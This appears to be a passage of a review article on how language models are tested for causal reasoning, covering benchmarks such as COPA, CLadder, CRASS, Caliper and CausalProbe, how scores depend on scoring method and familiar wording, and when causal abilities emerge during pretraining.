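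Balanced COPA removes the cues by adding a mirrored version of each of the 500 training items. In one original item, a woman hummed to herself, and the options are that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. In the mirrored item she trembled, so the correct option is that she was nervous. Each option is right once and wrong once, so no word in the options can predict the answer.

They then trained BERT, a similar model with 340 million parameters, on each version. They tested it separately on items that RoBERTa could solve without the premise ("easy") and on the rest ("hard").

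| Model and training set | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

BERT had used the cues when they were present, but it did nearly as well overall without them, and RoBERTa did slightly better. So the cues inflated scores on some items but didn't account for the models' overall success. In 2019, a model with under 0.4 billion parameters could already reach almost 90% when trained on COPA itself.

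### Reading the answer from probabilities or from text

A model can get a different score when we compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, as Yu and Zhou did on CLadder, than when we mark the text it writes. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much this matters for base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One of their questions says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Depending on the test, the model must either write the price of the coat or give the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting but wrong $3.

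One study compared more and less demanding ways of testing four skills: solving analogies, answering trick questions, predicting words and judging grammar. The more demanding methods generally gave lower scores, but the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This narrowing was statistically significant for every skill except answering trick questions. The study also tested a single 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction at different points in its training, and both skills appeared earlier with the less demanding methods.

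None of these skills is causal reasoning, but the same effect would make a causal ability appear in smaller models, or earlier in training, when testers compare probabilities than when they mark written answers.

Probability scoring tends to favour shorter options, because the probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose one option has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The products are 0.0625 and 0.09, so the second option scores higher, but averaging per token puts the first ahead. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, adjusted for length in this way on 74 BIG-bench tasks, including cause and effect, causal judgment and CRASS. Across the whole set, larger models gave higher probabilities to both the right and the wrong options,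 much as LaMDA had.

*ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of scoring on a causal test. Each item joins two events with a connective that expresses either cause or only order in time, and the items vary in which event comes first. Even the best of the seven models struggled to reach 80% accuracy.

### Answering directly or writing out the reasoning

Comparing "yes" and "no" as the next word also stops a model from reasoning in writing, which affects some model sizes more than others. In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported gains from written reasoning only in models of around 100 billion parameters. The size needed has since fallen. On METER's intervention questions, written reasoning helped the largest Qwen3 model but hurt the smallest, which widened the gap between them.

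Reasoning before answering helps more on some kinds of causal question than on others. It added 13 points to GPT-5.5's score on CLadder, where most questions involve a calculation. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, found no such gain on questions about causal judgment and about necessary and sufficient causes. One asks whether the last drop added to a tank was a necessary cause of its overflowing. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54.0% on these questions, where guessing would give 38%. On a task of counting objects in a long list, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini scored 90.0%.

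GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than their use of written reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Kazemi and colleagues also made each task harder until two Google models, one of them a reasoning model, scored below 70%, which could have removed questions on which reasoning helps. But they built the counting task the same way, and the gain there was still very large.

Models can also work through a question by writing code. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) compared direct answers with code-assisted ones on questions about statistical pitfalls. With code, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 60.7% to 56.7% on the easiest questions but rose from 17.8% to 32.8% on the hardest. One attempt at debugging could bring code-assisted scores back up to the level of direct answers, so some of the apparent reasoning failures were programs that didn't run.

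### Causal judgment and answers that cannot be marked

Causal judgment is one of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). When BBH was put together, no model had beaten the average human rater on any of its tasks, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). The causal judgment task has 187 short stories with yes/no questions, and the correct answers come from experiments on how people respond (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, 2025).

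In one story, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil it and notices that Janet hasn't, but does nothing. The machine breaks down. The question is whether Kate's not oiling it caused the breakdown, and the official answer is yes. A structural causal model of the factory wouldn't settle this, because people's answers also depend on whose job it was and on what Kate knew. Individuals often disagree with the majority, and the average human score is 69.6%.

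The task isn't purely causal, since 46 of the 187 questions ask whether someone did something intentionally. When Zhang and colleagues reused the stories for a new benchmark, they dropped those 46 and eight more that were duplicates or lacked essential information. The task also has fewer questions than CRASS, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

A model could respond to Kate's story by writing that Janet was mainly to blame but that Kate could have prevented the breakdown. That is a sensible thing to write, but a program looking for "yes" or "no" would mark it wrong. If models of three sizes were equally good at judging causes and differed only in how often they gave an answer the program could read, their scores might look like this:

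| Model | Answers the program can read | Correct among those | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Medium | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Large | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Reported accuracy doubles and passes 50% between the small and medium models, although causal judgement hasn't improved. A score well below chance suggests that a model isn't answering in the right form, because guessing in that form would score higher. Kazemi and colleagues examined such scores across their benchmark and found that most came from models that ran into their output limits and began to produce degenerate text before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 1.5% on a task about geometric shapes where guessing would give 6.2%. On the causal questions, no model fell more than a point below chance, so unreadable answers are harder to detect from those scores alone. Testers would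 need to report separately how many answers they could not read.

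## Whether scores reflect causal structure or familiar words

Larger models often score higher on causal tests. This may be because they are better at working out effects from the information in a question, or just because they know more causal facts. Either would usually be enough to correctly answer a CLadder question about smoking and cancer.

### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* argues that language models answer causal questions from remembered facts. It starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observations of a system can't settle what an intervention would do unless we add some causal assumptions. A language model trained only on text never intervenes in anything, but scale could still help it, because text often states the causal assumptions outright. We can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many towns and analysing the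 numbers, or by reading it on Wikipedia.

Zečević, Willig and their co-authors formalise this with what they call a meta SCM. One of their examples is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth could explain. Suppose we toss three fair coins for each country, one each for wealth, chocolate and prizes. Consumption is high (X = 1) if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and laureates are numerous (Y = 1) if the wealth and prize coins both do. Then:

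- P(Y = 1) = 1/4
- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4

Countries that eat a lot of chocolate have more Nobel laureates, but making a country eat more chocolate would not give it more laureates. An ordinary structural causal model (SCM) of this example has chocolate and prizes as its variables. A meta SCM has facts about that model as its variables, such as the list of its arrows. Someone who knows from this list that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, and knows that P(Y = 1) is 1/4, where Y is the prize variable, can conclude without an experiment that the probability would still be 1/4 if countries were made to eat more chocolate.

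The conjecture is that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the relevant fact and repeating that fact was the best way to predict the text. Fine-tuning would not change this, since it would only add the facts in the new data. Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text, showing that reciting its facts minimised the training error, and showing that models do recite them. Zečević and his co-authors tested only whether models recite the facts, because they considered the other two steps infeasible. The models failed this test so often that the researchers called them "weak parrots".

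The theorem doesn't rule out success on a test like CLadder, because a question can state the graph and so supply the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. The model then only has to calculate the answer.

One experiment in *Causal Parrots* is also hard to explain by recall alone. The model reads a short chain of causes and has to say what follows, for example whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Six of the questions use the made-up words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, so the model could not have learned those answers as facts from its training text. GPT-3 got none of the six right, and GPT-4 got them all. GPT-4 did miss two of the nine questions that included real phrases such as "poles melting", apparently because it brought in outside facts. Six questions are very few, and following a chain is much easier than adjusting for a confounder, but knowing more facts doesn't explain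 GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 on the made-up words.

Kıcıman and colleagues, who had reported GPT-4's high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, accepted an early version of the parrot account as a reasonable explanation of their results, but replied that causal knowledge drawn from text is useful in itself. Analysts of the hospital's records need to know whether severe illness affects who gets the drug or the drug causes complications, and they can't tell from the numbers. They normally ask a doctor, and a model that has learned from medical texts might save them some of that effort. *Causal Parrots* also recommends using models as a head start, but warns that they learn false statements along with true ones.

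*Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that models make better numerical predictions from small amounts of data when they see the correct variable names than when the names are anonymised. Relying on names is therefore a fault only when the question contains everything needed to answer it.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In an early attempt to separate reasoning from recall, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that models did well on but kept the general procedure. The tasks did not involve causal questions. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, or logic problems whose premises contradict common sense. Wu and colleagues call these versions "counterfactual" because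 the rules are unusual, not because the questions are on Pearl's third rung.

A model could fail simply because it misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, the study also included an easier question under the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 mostly beat chance under the changed rules but did much worse than under the usual ones. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the gap between the usual and changed rules, and 16 worked examples only narrowed it. On the logic problems, models did better when the correct verdict matched their bias toward treating the conclusion as true or false. A model biased toward answering that drugs generally help would have the same advantage on a question about a helpful drug.

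GPT-4's scores under the usual and changed rules also rose and fell together across easier and harder versions of a task. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They add that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when they have little time, though not necessarily when they have plenty. A drop in accuracy under changed rules therefore shows that familiarity helps, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure.

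### News published after training

Another way to limit recall is to ask about events after a model's training data ended. Chi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to test a distinction between two levels of causal reasoning. Level-1 reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the text in front of it, and is usually fast. Level-2 reasoning is slower and deduces causal knowledge, including some that is new to the model.

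Chi and colleagues argue that current models are limited to level 1, partly because a language model predicts each word from the words before it, while sentences often mention an effect before its cause. But predicting the next word well can require working out which event caused which, regardless of the order in which they are mentioned. Chi and colleagues concede that a model that has seen the same facts phrased in many ways may still infer the right relationship.

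Their benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, uses BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024, after the training data of all four models they tested ended (August 2023 at the latest). GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 3,461 questions for an easy version and 3,461 for a hard version, each with a short background passage. The hard version includes false cause-and-effect claims that GPT-3.5-turbo made up about the article.

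The table compares the CausalProbe results with those on two older tests, COPA and e-CARE. The scores in brackets are corrected for chance, which is assumed to be 50% for the older tests, which have two options, and 25% for CausalProbe, which appears to have four.

| | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 75.2% (0.50) | 68.4% (0.37) | 61.6% (0.49) | 56.5% (0.42) |
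| Llama 3, 8 billion | 93.7% (0.87) | 77.8% (0.56) | 71.5% (0.62) | 65.2% (0.54) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94.8% (0.90) | 81.4% (0.63) | 73.2% (0.64) | 67.1% (0.56) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% (0.98) | 86.1% (0.72) | 75.8% (0.68) | 69.2% (0.59) |

Chi and colleagues attribute the models' lower accuracy on CausalProbe to its use of recent news. After the correction, however, three of the four models do better on its easy version than on e-CARE. The hard version still looks harder than e-CARE for GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, but every model's accuracy falls more from COPA to e-CARE than from e-CARE to the hard version. COPA and e-CARE were both public before any of these models appeared, though e-CARE came out after GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended. Difficulty can therefore vary at least as much between older tests as between older and newer ones.

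Flawed questions explain only a little of the result. Volunteers answered 260 of the hard questions, with three people answering each one. For 232 of those questions, at least two of the three people answered correctly. On those 232, Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3%, up from 69.2%, and Llama 2 did slightly worse than before.

Chi and colleagues also ran a statistical check on whether CausalProbe's text was new to the models, but it is less convincing than the publication dates. It measures how improbable a text's least predictable words are under a model, on the assumption that unseen text contains more improbable words. With Llama 3, CausalProbe scored lower than COPA. By that assumption CausalProbe would be the more familiar text, but they read the lower score as a sign that it was new.

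CausalProbe also can't cleanly separate the two levels of reasoning, because finding a cause in the passage counts as level 1. Newer models can find causes in a passage well even when they are unlikely to have memorised the links, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did on METER's discovery questions.

### Replacing "smoking" with X1

Yu and Zhou designed Caliper to test the role of familiar words more directly. It replaces the variable names in a CLadder question with placeholders, such as X1 for "smoking" and X2 for "cancer", and is meant to keep the probabilities, causal graph and correct answer the same. A model that calculates the answer should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on a learned association between smoking and cancer should do worse on the version with placeholders.

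CRASS and e-CARE have no list of variables, so Caliper replaces every noun in them instead. The table gives average accuracy for five models with 3.8 billion to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion to about a trillion. (The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which gave the same answer to every question.)

| Test | Wording | Small models | Large models | Difference |
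|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention | Original | 61.8% | 64.2% | +2.4 |
| | Replaced | 54.2% | 57.5% | +3.3 |
| CRASS | Original | 74.8% | 91.6% | +16.8 |
| | Replaced | 47.8% | 62.0% | +14.2 |
| e-CARE | Original | 68.3% | 81.1% | +12.8 |
| | Replaced | 57.2% | 63.0% | +5.8 |

On CLadder's intervention questions, the large models lost almost as much accuracy as the small ones (6.7 points versus 7.6). Newer releases did no better than older ones, with Llama 4, Qwen3-Max and the later DeepSeek-V3 models losing 5.0 to 9.8 points. Only Hermes 3, a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 tuned by another company, lost no accuracy on CLadder, but it lost 33 points on CRASS.

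Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar words. But if scores drop by the same amount across model sizes, that doesn't support the idea that large models do better because they know more facts. If that were the whole explanation, replacing the words should hurt large models more and bring their scores down to those of the small ones. After the replacement, large models kept less than half of their advantage on e-CARE and most of it on CRASS. On CLadder, they had hardly any advantage even with the original words.

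### Where the names mattered

The loss also varied with the type of question. These are the averages for the five small models on CLadder:

| Type of question | Rung | Original | Replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | Intervention | 72.0% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Collider bias | Intervention | 58.5% | 50.8% | 7.7 |
| Back-door adjustment | Intervention | 53.1% | 48.3% | 4.8 |
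| Counterfactual with no randomness | Counterfactual | 60.6% | 57.7% | 2.8 |
| Indirect effect | Counterfactual | 52.2% | 49.0% | 3.2 |
| Direct effect | Counterfactual | 54.3% | 51.3% | 3.0 |
| Effect on the treated | Counterfactual | 54.2% | 52.0% | 2.1 |
| Correlation | Association | 50.5% | 51.2% | −0.7 |
| Probability of an outcome | Association | 50.5% | 50.4% | 0.2 |

Scores fell most on questions about average treatment effects. Yu and Zhou point out that these are closest in form to claims a model could memorise, such as "smoking causes cancer". They also found that scores fell sharply for stories about vaccines (21.3 points) and obesity (16.7), and rose 8.8 points for stories about water. But scores for stories about penguins fell 18.5 points, although results varied widely between models, and it's hard to see what strong causal beliefs the models would have had about penguins.

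Yu and Zhou argue that if placeholders simply made every question harder, accuracy on the association questions would have fallen too. But the small models averaged only 50.8% on those questions without placeholders, which is about what guessing would give. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence against that explanation.

The same problem affects Yu and Zhou's check on CLadder's existing questions with nonsense words. Replacing the nonsense words with placeholders made no difference, which they take as evidence that only meaningful names matter. But Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to all of these intervention questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance. The poor scores are better evidence for Yu and Zhou's view, since they show that these models couldn't handle unfamiliar words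 when they had to answer at once.

The counterfactual questions with no randomness make a fairer comparison, because accuracy on them started about 11 points above chance. On questions about average treatment effects, the models lost nearly half of their margin over chance. A proportional loss on the counterfactuals would have been about five points, but accuracy fell by 2.8. This is modest evidence that names matter more for some kinds of question than for others.

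The same accuracy after the names change wouldn't prove that a model reasons causally either. Placeholders don't change the numbers, so a model that just compared the first two probabilities would score the same on both versions and still get the hospital example wrong.

### When the placeholders break the question

Some replacements change the problem as well as its wording. Yu and Zhou print three questions that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly only in the original wording. In one, freckles are X3 in the stated probabilities but X2 in the question about the effect, and X2 also stands for "treatment" earlier in the text. A careful reader could not be sure what the question was about, and the model's confidence in its wrong answer was only 0.527.

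In another example, Caliper changes "drinking coffee" to "X2 coffee" but leaves "drink coffee" as it is. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that placeholders sometimes produce awkward grammar, but they argue that this can't explain why the losses cluster in certain rungs and stories. They chose the three examples for their large drops in confidence, so faults like these may be less common in the full set. But none of the three states a causal graph, so if the models saw the questions in that form, they had to infer the graph partly from words that Caliper removes.

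Removing nouns lowers accuracy more on CRASS and e-CARE, where the reader has to supply the causal knowledge. In the CRASS item about the woman who sees a fire, replacing the nouns turns the question into what would have happened if X1 had touched X2. Nobody can tell whether X1 would have been burned without knowing that X2 is a fire, so even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy. Losses tended to grow with the number of nouns replaced. On e-CARE, an average of 21% of models switched from right to wrong on items with up to two replaced nouns, compared with 37% on items with eight or more. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on memorised associations, but also if the items had become impossible to answer.

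### Unfamiliar names with room to reason

Caliper's main tests required a direct "yes" or "no", so models couldn't write out a calculation and may have fallen back on what the names suggested.

Yu and Zhou tried several prompts on the small models. Telling the models to list the graph and the intervention reduced the average loss from 7.0 points to 3.8, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. When told to do a causal calculation in four steps, the models gave no usable answer in nearly half of cases. Showing five solved examples worked better for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then scored 72.2% with placeholders, versus 64.0% on the original wording without examples.

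In Caliper, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, less than the average for the other large models on each benchmark. These figures are rough because about 20% of its outputs contained no usable answer. The significance of the 3.2-point loss also depends on the starting score. Vamosi and Forkert cite an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% on 100 CLadder questions. If its starting score in Caliper was close to that, it kept most of its ability on CLadder when the names were changed.

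Corr2Cause is a stronger test of this kind because its variables are abstract from the start and its questions contain all the necessary information, so o3-mini can't have done so much better than GPT-4 just by knowing more facts about the world. But even GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing on CounterBench's abstract questions, which may be partly because of how they are worded.

In a small pilot, *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026) gave one model the same numbers with meaningful labels and with codes. The model reliably chose the correct causal structure when the labels were meaningful, but with codes it often chose wrongly or changed its answer, mostly where it had to disregard a misleading correlation.

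Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared direct answers with written reasoning in more than 20 models. Each prompt describes two independent causes of one effect and asks for a probability, such as how likely one cause is when the effect and the other cause are present. Half of the prompts replace names like "interest rates" with random strings of ten characters. No base rates are given, so there are no correct answers. Dettki and colleagues instead checked whether all of a model's answers fitted a single formula:

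P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability of the effect when neither cause is present. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the probability of the effect is 0.10 with neither cause, 0.82 with one and about 0.96 with both.

Most models' answers fitted the formula well, even with random names. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt worsened the fit, especially when the names were random, and written reasoning improved it. Dettki and colleagues therefore show that many models can apply a causal structure consistently without familiar words, but they don't show that the models would calculate a correct value.

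Researchers can also keep the familiar words but make them unhelpful for finding the answer. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similarly worded questions that have opposite answers and involve the same events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. If a model trains on one question in a pair and is tested on the other, it will get the answer wrong if it relies on the similar wording. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* instead describes fine-tuning models on observations from an invented world before asking them about interventions in it.

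The repair tasks in *ACED* keep realistic names but assign causal roles at random, so GPT-6 Astra could not have recalled the mechanisms it explained correctly. No study covered here tests several sizes of one model family on the same questions with and without familiar names while letting the models reason at length. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the gap between small and large models comes from better calculation.

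## When causal abilities appear during pretraining

Researchers can plot a model's scores at successive checkpoints against the number of tokens it has been trained on. A rise in scores mostly reflects the additional training, because the model's design stays fixed and its data usually comes from the same mixture for most of the run. However, the curve can only show that an ability appeared between two checkpoints, and the ability might appear at a different point in a run with a different random seed.

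When an ability seems to appear can also depend on how answers are scored. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B trained on 3.9 trillion tokens ranked the correct answer first on 53% of prompts but generated it on only 17%. After 5 billion more tokens, these figures rose to 64% and 22%, and the released model reached 69% and 30%. If the threshold is 50%, the ability had appeared by 3.9 trillion tokens when measured by ranking, but it never appeared when measured by generation. The data mixture changed after the 3.9-trillion-token checkpoint, so the quick gain may come more from the new data than from the extra training.

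Lettered options cause a similar delay. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1.3 billion for any one token, and scored it on MMLU exam questions in two ways during training. One way compares the probabilities of the answer texts, and the other checks whether the model predicts the right letter. The letter scores started to rise only at around 1 trillion tokens, later than the other scores. A causal test with lettered options could therefore fail to detect causal ability during roughly the first trillion tokens of such a run.

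### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of checkpoints in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, using about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training (the first 300 billion for Pythia). They say a task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed level, such as 80%.

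The models first learned to copy a string of letters. Next they learned to perform simple operations on letters, extract facts from a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic came after that, then simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and other complex reasoning. The order was similar across models. The rank correlation between two models' orderings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64.

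*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the same early stage in a multilingual model. By 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat words with 94% accuracy, but it didn't begin to translate words that share no spelling with their translations until around 11 billion. In between, up to 56% of its outputs on the translation task were copied from the prompt. At first it mostly copied the worked examples, and later the word it was supposed to translate. An early checkpoint might fail a causal question in the same way, by repeating one of the events.

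The order of skills is less consistent when Liu and colleagues set the threshold as a fraction of each model's best score on the task. The average correlation is 0.53 with a threshold of half the best score, compared with 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50%. They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a model that peaks at 20% would pass at 10%, before it can do the task.

The drop may also be due to how Liu and colleagues rank the tasks that a model never learns, which they put in one group at the end. If two models fail to learn the same five tasks out of ten and learn the other five in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still average 0.86. Some of the agreement under fixed thresholds could therefore reflect which tasks are too hard to learn rather than when the others appear. A relative threshold removes most of this effect, because a model usually passes half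 of its own best score at some point.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged at the same time as its parts or later. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. All three involved finding the first letter of a word.

None of the 91 tasks tests causal reasoning, so the study bears on it only indirectly. The closest items are a logic task with the rule "If it rains, the ground gets wet" and a pronoun task about a trophy that didn't fit in a suitcase "because it was too big". The logic task also gives an unreliable date, because it has only 12 true/false questions. A model that guessed would get at least ten right about 2% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the 80% level at least once. (When Liu and colleagues required a pass at three checkpoints in a row, the average correlation between models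 was still 0.79.)

If the same order applies to causal questions, a model should learn to find a cause stated in a passage well before it learns to calculate the drug's effect in the hospital example, which takes several steps of arithmetic. Qwen3 models showed this order on METER as model size increased. But models sometimes learned composite tasks before their parts, so we can't assume that a model must learn every part of a causal calculation before it can do the whole.

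Liu and colleagues could also predict much of a composite task's learning curve without testing the checkpoints on it. They recorded the model's internal activity when it answered each task correctly, then predicted the curve for one task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. The method might also work for causal tests, but researchers would first need to measure the curves of some tasks of similar complexity.

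### Causal test scores at checkpoints

Few scores on causal tests have been published for the checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and LLM360. *Pythia* (2023) reports results on eight benchmarks partway through training, at just under 207 billion tokens, but none of the eight is a causal test. The closest is probably PIQA, in which a model picks the better way to achieve an everyday physical goal. At that point the 70-million-parameter model scored 60% and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. OLMoE seems to have levelled off at around 80% on COPA by the end of training, at about 5 trillion tokens, but scores that late can't show when it learned the task.

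Xia and colleagues came closer in their study of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested between 18 and 36 checkpoints of each model on their 74 BIG-bench tasks. They plotted the average over all 74 tasks but showed separate curves for only 18, none of which is one of the three causal tasks.

Average accuracy depended mainly on how well the model predicted text. Models of different sizes had similar accuracy when they had the same perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Du and colleagues later found much the same with loss itself. When an ability appears also depends on whether we measure training in tokens or computation. Larger OPT models were more accurate after the same number of tokens, but after the same amount of computation, all but the very smallest models did better than larger ones because they had been trained on much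 more text.

Xia and colleagues also picked out six tasks on which accuracy seems to jump when we compare only the finished models. Across checkpoints, accuracy on these tasks rose gradually, though individual curves were noisy. Accuracy on causal judgment and CRASS, which appears to jump between PaLM's two largest sizes, could also have risen gradually across checkpoints, but nobody has published the checkpoint scores needed to check.

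### How often the training text states a cause

A model may learn different causal facts at very different times, depending on how often they appear in its training text. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, examined this with two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is public. OLMo was trained on the Dolma collection and BLOOM on ROOTS. In Dolma, "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both collections, exact statements of correct causal relations were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

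Feng and colleagues took causal relations from two databases, ConceptNet and CauseNet, and asked the models about both directions of each, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether lung cancer causes smoking. They grouped the relations by how often they occur in the training text and compared each group's frequency with the models' accuracy on it. In the table, the linear correlation is high only if accuracy rises with frequency along a straight line, while the rank correlation is high if accuracy rises consistently.

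| Model | Relations from | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | ConceptNet | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| OLMo | CauseNet | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BLOOM | ConceptNet | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM | CauseNet | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Accuracy generally rose with frequency, but not in proportion to it, possibly because the first few mentions help much more than later ones. Feng and colleagues describe all of these correlations as strong, but BLOOM's was only 0.01. Averaging also removes much of the noise, so correlations between group averages look stronger than correlations between individual questions would.

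These results don't establish that frequency itself improves accuracy, because relations that people write about often may also be easier for other reasons, such as having more familiar words or a clearer causal direction. Feng and colleagues therefore controlled the frequencies themselves. They invented 100 causal relations between made-up things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each one 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into ordinary documents from Dolma, and fine-tuned OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with every increase in frequency. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added increasing numbers of reversed or negated ones, the model answered "yes" to the correct relation less often.

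In Pearl's notation, the experiment compares values of P(correct | do(frequency = n)), so it is good evidence that repetition itself improves recall. However, it tested only four frequencies, on a model that had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning. Feng and colleagues did not test pretraining checkpoints either, but the counts give a rough idea of the timing. Dolma has about 3 trillion tokens, so if its statements about smoking were evenly spread, a model would encounter 100 of them in the first 22 billion tokens. For a relation stated only 100 times, it would have to train on the whole collection to encounter as many. On this account, models learn different causal relations at different points in pretraining, and may still not have learned rare ones by the end.

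Frequency doesn't determine how a model should answer when the circumstances change. Rain may cause flooding in a city with poor drainage but not in one with good drainage. Feng and colleagues asked models about causal relations, first with no context and then with a context that weakened the relation. On one set of relations, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers fell from 69% to 27%, OLMo's from 65% to 42%, and BLOOM's only from 63% to 60%. BLOOM is a base model and the other two had instruction tuning, so the difference may come from later training rather than pretraining.

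### Training a small model on a causal rule

Ordinary training text contains too many causal statements for anyone to know exactly what a model learned from. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a 67-million-parameter model from scratch only on examples of transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

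More precisely, they call X irrelevant to Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every x, and say that X causes Y otherwise. (The full definition also allows other variables to be held fixed.) Transitivity does not always hold under this definition. For example, a drug might help patients in one way but harm them equally by causing complications. The drug would then affect complications, and complications would affect recovery, but the drug would have no overall effect on recovery. Vashishtha and colleagues assume that effects never cancel exactly in this way.

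Each training example listed the arrows of a small graph in words and asked whether one variable causes another. The variables had random names of one to three characters. The roughly 175,000 examples were all chains of three to six variables. In one training set every arrow pointed forward, and in others some of the chains had arrows reversed at random. The table compares models trained on each kind of set with GPT-4, which was given no worked examples. Both small models used the same method of tracking word positions.

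| Test | Trained on forward chains only | Trained on mixed chains | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 7 variables | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 79% | 78% | 89% |
| Chain with random reversals, 15 variables | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| Fully reversed chain, 6 variables | 20% | 98% | 92% |
| Branching graph, 12 variables | 62% | 68% | 86% |
| Forward chain with longer names, 6 variables | 64% | 50% | 100% |

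Guessing would give 50%, so both small models could handle forward chains more than twice as long as any they had seen. But the model trained only on forward chains scored 20% on reversed chains, which suggests that it had not learned transitivity. In a forward chain, a cause always appears in the text before its effects, so a model could get every training question right by answering "yes" whenever the first variable in the question appears earlier in the text than the second.

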